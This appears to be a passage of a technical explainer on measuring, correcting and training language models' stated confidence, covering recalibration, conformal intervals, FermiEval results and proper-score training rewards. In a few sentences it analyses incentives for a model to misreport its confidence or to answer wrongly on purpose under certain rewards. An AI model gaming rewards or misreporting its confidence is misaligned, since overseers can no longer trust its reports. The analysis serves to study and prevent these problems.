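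In the six-day test of chatbots described earlier, Claude's coverage was compatible with its claimed 90%. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5 was underconfident three quarters of the way through the work, when it estimated an average 17% chance of success but 27% of its attempts succeeded. The gap is about twice the standard error of the success rate, so it is probably real. But these estimates were barely better than guessing at distinguishing successes from failures, since a success had a 52% chance of being ranked above a failure. The average estimate rose back to 61% among reviewers who saw Claude's finished code.

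## Correcting and training a model's stated uncertainty

An evaluator can use a model's past results to correct the probabilities and intervals it states. A developer can instead train the model to state better ones.

### Recalibrating probabilities

Replacing each of the coding agent's 90% forecasts with its actual pass rate of 70% lowers its Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21. Statisticians call this kind of correction recalibration.

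If a forecaster uses many different probabilities, the evaluator needs a rule that corrects all of them. A common one is

ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)) = *a* + *b* · ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the stated probability and *r* the corrected one. Software chooses *a* and *b* to minimize the log loss on held-out cases, which are predictions with known outcomes that the evaluator sets aside for this purpose. Suppose that events given a 50% chance happen 40% of the time, and events given a 90% chance happen 70% of the time. Then *a* is −0.41 and *b* is 0.57, and the rule turns a stated 99% into 90%.

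A correction based on too few outcomes can make forecasts worse. If the agent's true pass rate is 70% and the evaluator estimates it from *n* independent tasks, the error in the estimate adds 0.21/*n* to the expected Brier score. With 60 tasks that is 0.0035, much less than the gain of 0.04 from the correction. With 5 tasks it is 0.042, which cancels the gain. The evaluator should also test the corrected forecasts on new tasks, because the correction partly fits chance patterns in the old ones.

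Recalibration with a positive *b* keeps tasks in the same order, so it can remove calibration error but cannot help the agent distinguish likely passes from likely failures. A correction for one model may also be wrong for another. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the need for recalibration depends on the model and the dataset.

### Widening intervals by a conformal adjustment

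Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use held-out cases to give predictions a guaranteed coverage. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, describe a version for intervals that a language model states:

1. For each of *n* held-out cases, compute how far the outcome *y* lies outside its interval from *l* to *u*. This distance is *s* = max(*l* − *y*, *y* − *u*), which is negative if the outcome is inside.
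2. Sort the distances from smallest to largest and take the one with rank ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. Extend every new interval by this distance at both ends.

For the agent's 60 tasks and a 90% level, the rank is ⌈0.9 × 61⌉ = 55, and the 55th smallest distance is the sixth largest. If the 12 misses were by 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 15, 20, 30 and 45 minutes, that distance is 9 minutes. The evaluator then extends every interval by 9 minutes at each end, so 20 to 60 minutes becomes 11 to 69.

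The method assumes that the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. The new distance is then equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the ranking of distances. The chance that it is no larger than the 55th smallest held-out distance is therefore at least 55/61, or 90.2%, however bad the original intervals were.

A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 held-out cases. With 98, the new case has a 1 in 99 chance of missing by more than all of them, which is above 1%, so no distance in the sample is large enough. With exactly 99, the adjustment equals the largest distance, so one extreme outcome determines the width of every interval. A guarantee at level 1 − α needs at least 1/α − 1 cases, which is 9 for 90% and 19 for 95%.

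*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* applied a conformal adjustment to its 95% intervals separately for each combination of model, effort setting and dataset. It flagged groups with fewer than 15 held-out cases as too small, but that threshold is too low because groups of 15 to 18 cases cannot support a 95% guarantee either.

That paper also scaled the adjustment to each interval's stated width, because its quantities ranged from proportions to values in the thousands. The coding agent's time estimates also vary in scale. Adding 9 minutes at each end turns an interval of 5 to 10 minutes into −4 to 19, but barely changes an interval of several hours. If the evaluator takes logarithms first, the adjustment divides the lower bound and multiplies the upper bound by the same factor. The evaluator can also adjust each bound separately, which suits an agent whose tasks nearly always run too long when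 they fall outside the interval.

#### What the guarantee means

The 90% is marginal coverage, which is an average over all cases and over all the held-out samples the evaluator might have drawn. So an evaluator who needs 90% coverage on hard tasks has to adjust the intervals using only hard tasks.

Adjusting intervals on one held-out sample does not guarantee 90% coverage in later use. With 60 independent held-out tasks, the long-run coverage of the adjusted intervals will be between about 83% and 96% in nine samples out of ten. With 500 tasks, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%.

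*QuantSightBench* points out that a conformal method wraps an existing predictor, so it does not test whether the model itself can state calibrated intervals. Evaluators should therefore report the coverage of both the original and the adjusted intervals.

### A worked case: FermiEval

Epstein and colleagues tested the adjustment on FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, a US school competition. Each answer is a power of ten, such as 10¹³ for the number of pennies that would cover Pennsylvania. They used 500 questions to compute the adjustment and another 500 to test it. The models gave the lower and upper exponents of intervals at confidence levels from 90% to 99.8%.

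The main models were small and are now old: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model, which the paper calls Grok-3-mini in the text and Grok-4-fast in the results. On average, their 99% intervals contained only about 65% of the answers. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly changed coverage.

Epstein and colleagues also tried a correction that uses token probabilities. They took GPT-4o-mini's probabilities for the exponent and added them up, starting with the most probable value, until the total passed the requested level. The interval ran from the smallest to the largest value included. They could not use this method on the other models because too few token probabilities were available. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, with interval scores in powers of ten.

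| Level | Coverage as stated | Coverage from token probabilities | Score as stated | Score from token probabilities | Score after conformal adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

The conformal adjustment brought coverage close to the requested level for all three models and had the best score at every level. Token probabilities improved coverage at the 90% level but made the score worse, because the penalty for wider intervals outweighed the reduction in penalties for misses.

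According to the abstract, the adjustment reduced the interval score by 54%, but the average reductions in the results section are 25.2%, 27.8% and 59.4% at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels. The 54% figure matches the reduction for GPT-4o-mini alone at the 99% level.

Even with the right coverage, the adjusted 99% intervals may be of little use. GPT-4o-mini's score of 109 means either the intervals span dozens of powers of ten, or the 1% or so of answers still outside them fall outside by dozens of powers of ten. With 500 held-out questions, the fifth-largest miss sets the adjustment, so a few wild estimates can widen every interval.

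#### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues propose that a model has a reasonable distribution for the answer but has access to only part of it each time it responds. Under their "perception tunnel" hypothesis, this part starts at a random place and contains a share β of the probability, and the model treats it as the whole distribution. A stated 90% interval then contains 90% of that part, so its true coverage is 0.9β.

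This would explain why coverage barely changes with the requested level. If β is 0.65, coverage should be about 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels. GPT-4o-mini's figures of 63%, 59% and 64% fit this within sampling error. But a model whose intervals didn't depend on the requested level would produce the same pattern, so the match is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

The hypothesis also suggests a correction that needs no held-out outcomes. The user asks the model for a 90% interval many times, then takes the 5% quantile of the lower bounds and the 95% quantile of the upper bounds as the corrected interval. Epstein and colleagues prove that these bounds approach the correct quantiles whatever β is, but they report no experiment with the method. If the model repeats the same error in every reply, more replies will not correct it.

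### When the model or the conditions change

The conformal guarantee can fail if the operator changes the model's settings after computing the adjustment. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models on four sets of questions with fixed answer options. For such questions, the conformal method gives a set of options instead of an interval, and the set should contain the right answer 90% of the time. They kept the trained models and the questions the same but used four temperatures and three levels of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with less precision to save memory.

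The table shows average coverage when the models ran at a temperature of 0.5 with 4-bit quantization.

| Question set | Held-out cases run with the same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On a fourth set, the average changes were only a few points. The effect also varied between models. On DBpedia-14, average coverage with other settings ranged from 79.5% to 94.6%.

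Lowering the temperature moves probability towards the option the model rates most likely. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at a temperature of 1, and the prediction set includes every option above 15%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 91%, 7% and 2%. If the second option is right, the set contains the right answer at a temperature of 1 but not at 0.5.

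Intervals that a model writes as text may depend less on temperature, so these figures do not indicate how much the coding agent's coverage would fall. But the same reasoning applies to a new prompt or model version, because the distances by which the old intervals missed no longer show how far the new ones will miss. Doula and Mühlhäuser tested one remedy, which is to compute the adjustment for every setting the operator might use and apply the largest. This restored coverage in nearly all cases but produced larger sets.

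The guarantee also weakens when errors are correlated within a session. In the extreme case, all five of the coding agent's tasks in a session would miss by the same distance. The 60 distances would then contain only 12 different values, and the 55th smallest would be the 11th of those 12. A new session's distance is equally likely to fall in any of the 13 positions relative to the 12 old values, and the adjusted intervals would cover it in 11 of them, so coverage would be 11/13, or about 85%, instead of 90%.

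The evaluator can restore the guarantee by picking one task at random from each session and applying the method to those 12 tasks. The rank is 12, so the adjustment is the largest of the 12 distances and coverage is at least 12/13, about 92%. This discards most of the data, and 12 sessions are too few for a 95% guarantee.

### Proper scores as training rewards

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model's stated confidence has no effect on the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the confidence:

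reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 or 0. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states a confidence *c*, the expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)².

The expected reward is maximized by stating a confidence of *c* = *p*, which gives *p*². This value is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the reward closes the loophole described earlier, in the same way as adding a loss of 1 for a wrong answer.

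The log score does not work in the same way. With *c* = *p*, the expected reward would be

*p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*),

which is negative when *p* is below about 65%. A model whose best answer had a 60% chance would therefore do better to answer wrongly on purpose with a confidence of 0, which earns a reward of 0. Increasing the reward for correctness shrinks this range but cannot eliminate it, because the log score's penalty is unbounded.

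#### Experiments with the combined reward

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so the model would often lack information. Training with the combined reward instead of the ordinary one reduced calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, and accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for the ordinary reward.

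Most of this improvement came from the model learning how often it was right overall. With the ordinary reward, its Brier score was 0.37, and its confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A constant confidence equal to its accuracy would have scored about 0.23. The combined reward brought the score to 0.21, so only about 0.02 of the improvement came from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

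A separate model trained to predict whether the answers were right did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with a Brier score of 0.22 and a calibration error of 0.07, but it required running two models. Prompting the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty helped much less, reducing calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34.

#### ConfTuner

ConfTuner, a method by Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, trains only the stated confidence. The model answers a question, and the software reads the probability *qᵢ* that it will state each confidence from 0% to 100%. With *y* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

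Σ *qᵢ* (*y* − *i*/100)².

This is the average Brier score over the confidences the model might state. The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to its true chance of being right. The answer is already fixed when the software computes the loss, so the loss does not reward the model for answering wrongly on purpose.

Training used 2,000 HotpotQA questions and took four minutes on four graphics processors. For Llama 3.1 8B, calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.48 to 0.04. Averaged over five question sets, the chance that a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 59% to 67%. The trained Llama's confidence in GPT-4o's answers had an average calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own confidence.

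### Five proper rewards compared

All strictly proper scores reward honest probabilities, but training with different ones can produce different forecasters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B separately with five scores, two of them from the beta family described earlier. They trained on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested on 965 others. The model saw only news from before each forecast date.

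| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta (2, 8) | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta (8, 8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |

About 28.5% of the test events happened, so a constant forecast at that rate would have scored 0.204. Training roughly doubled the model's advantage over this baseline. The improvement over the untrained model is statistically significant for every reward, but the significance test assumes that the questions are independent, and some may depend on the same events.

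The small differences between rewards are less certain because most conditions had only one training run. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions three times. The average Brier score was 0.1651 for log training and 0.1662 for Brier training, which reversed the original order, but runs with the same reward differed by more than this gap. Log training remained better calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.043, compared with 0.066 for Brier training. Three of the paper's five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software produced the questions, so an independent replication would be valuable.

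#### Why the results can differ

The same forecast is best under both scores, but they differ in how much they penalize other forecasts. In this experiment, the model wrote eight forecasts for each question, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. If an event happens, a forecast of 10% scores 0.17 higher than one of 1% under the Brier reward, and a forecast of 60% scores 0.09 higher than one of 50%. Under the log reward, the differences are 2.30 and 0.18. Log training therefore gives much more weight to correcting forecasts that were confidently wrong. With limited data and training time, the model cannot correct every error, so the choice of reward affects which errors remain.

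The poor calibration of the beta (8, 8) forecaster fits this explanation. Its score weights a 10% threshold less than a thousandth as heavily as a 50% threshold, so training gave the model little reward for distinguishing a 5% chance from a 15% chance. Most of the events did not happen, so many of the best forecasts were probably low. However, the rewards also led to different amounts of reasoning, from an average of 363 tokens per answer for the spherical reward to 2,692 for beta (8, 8), so the scores may not be the only cause.

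The training method can also make a proper reward improper. Many methods subtract the average reward for a group of forecasts from each forecast's reward, then divide the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Turtel and colleagues left out the division because it changes the scale of the reward from group to group. With the Brier reward and a group of eight similar forecasts, the division would make the reward behave like absolute error, which favours a forecast of 100% for any event that is more likely than not.

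Comparing forecasts within a group also works only if the forecasts vary. If the coding agent says 90% every time, all its forecasts for a task get the same reward and it learns nothing about which confidence to state. Training therefore depends on the confidences a model already produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by first training the model on examples that change how it states confidence.

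### Training agents to predict their own failure

An agent can learn which tasks it will fail without learning to recognize when a particular attempt is going badly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state at every step the chance that its current attempt would succeed. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and the agent succeeded in about 20% of attempts. It received a reward for success and another based on the squared error of its confidence. Hathidara tested four versions of this reward, with one training run each.

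Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score fell from 0.25 to between 0.044 and 0.054. The agent learned less than these figures suggest. Failed attempts last longer, so only 5.7% of steps came from successful ones. A constant forecast of 5.7% would have a Brier score of 0.054 and no calibration error.

The agent's ability to separate successes from failures improved less. In the first three steps, the chance that a step from a successful attempt had higher confidence than one from a failed attempt rose from 69% to between 74% and 79%. But an agent can do well on this measure just by recognizing easy tasks, because attempts at them succeed more often.

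Hathidara therefore also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The chance of ranking them correctly was 61% before training and between 59% and 66% afterwards, with no significant improvement. Few tasks had both successes and failures, so the test could have missed a moderate effect. In a second game, TextWorld, this measure improved by 7 percentage points in the first three steps of an attempt, but not over the whole attempt.

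An operator could use the ALFWorld agent's confidence to decide which tasks to give to a person, but not to decide which attempts to stop. The untrained coding agents described earlier had a similar weakness, since their estimates fell about as much during successful attempts as during failed ones.

One version of the reward also gave the agent a reason to misreport its confidence. To discourage it from always stating 0% or 100%, Hathidara added 0.4*c*(1 − *c*) to the reward for a confidence *c*. If the true chance is *p*, the agent then maximizes its expected reward by reporting (*p* + 0.2)/1.4 instead of *p*. For a step with a 5.7% chance of success, that is about 18%, and the difference of 13 points is close to this version's remaining calibration error of 0.115.

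### Whether the training carries over

A model trained on one set of tasks may learn how often it succeeds on those tasks rather than how to judge its own work. If the coding agent learned to state 70% confidence on every task and then moved to a repository where it passes 30% of tasks, it would be overconfident by 40 percentage points. The experiments with the combined reward and ConfTuner tested for this problem by training on one type of question and measuring calibration error on others.

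| Training | Model | Error on the type used for training | Error on other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Combined reward, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.49 → 0.25 |
| ConfTuner, HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
| ConfTuner, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |
| ConfTuner, HotpotQA | Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 |

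For the combined reward, the first figure in each pair is for the same model trained with the ordinary reward. For ConfTuner, it is for the untrained model.

Calibration on the other question sets improved in every row, so the models learned more than the success rate of their training set. After HotpotQA training with the combined reward, a right answer on those other sets had a 68% chance of having higher confidence than a wrong one, compared with 50% after ordinary training. But the remaining calibration errors, between 0.13 and 0.25, are large.

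Improving calibration can also reduce accuracy. Damani and colleagues trained the mathematics model on 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty before using the combined reward. The examples lowered its calibration error on other subjects to 0.18, but they also lowered its accuracy on those subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

All of these tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and mostly short questions, so it is unclear how well such training would transfer between long coding tasks in a frontier model. A developer who moves a trained agent to new work should collect new outcomes there, measure the remaining error and recalibrate if necessary.
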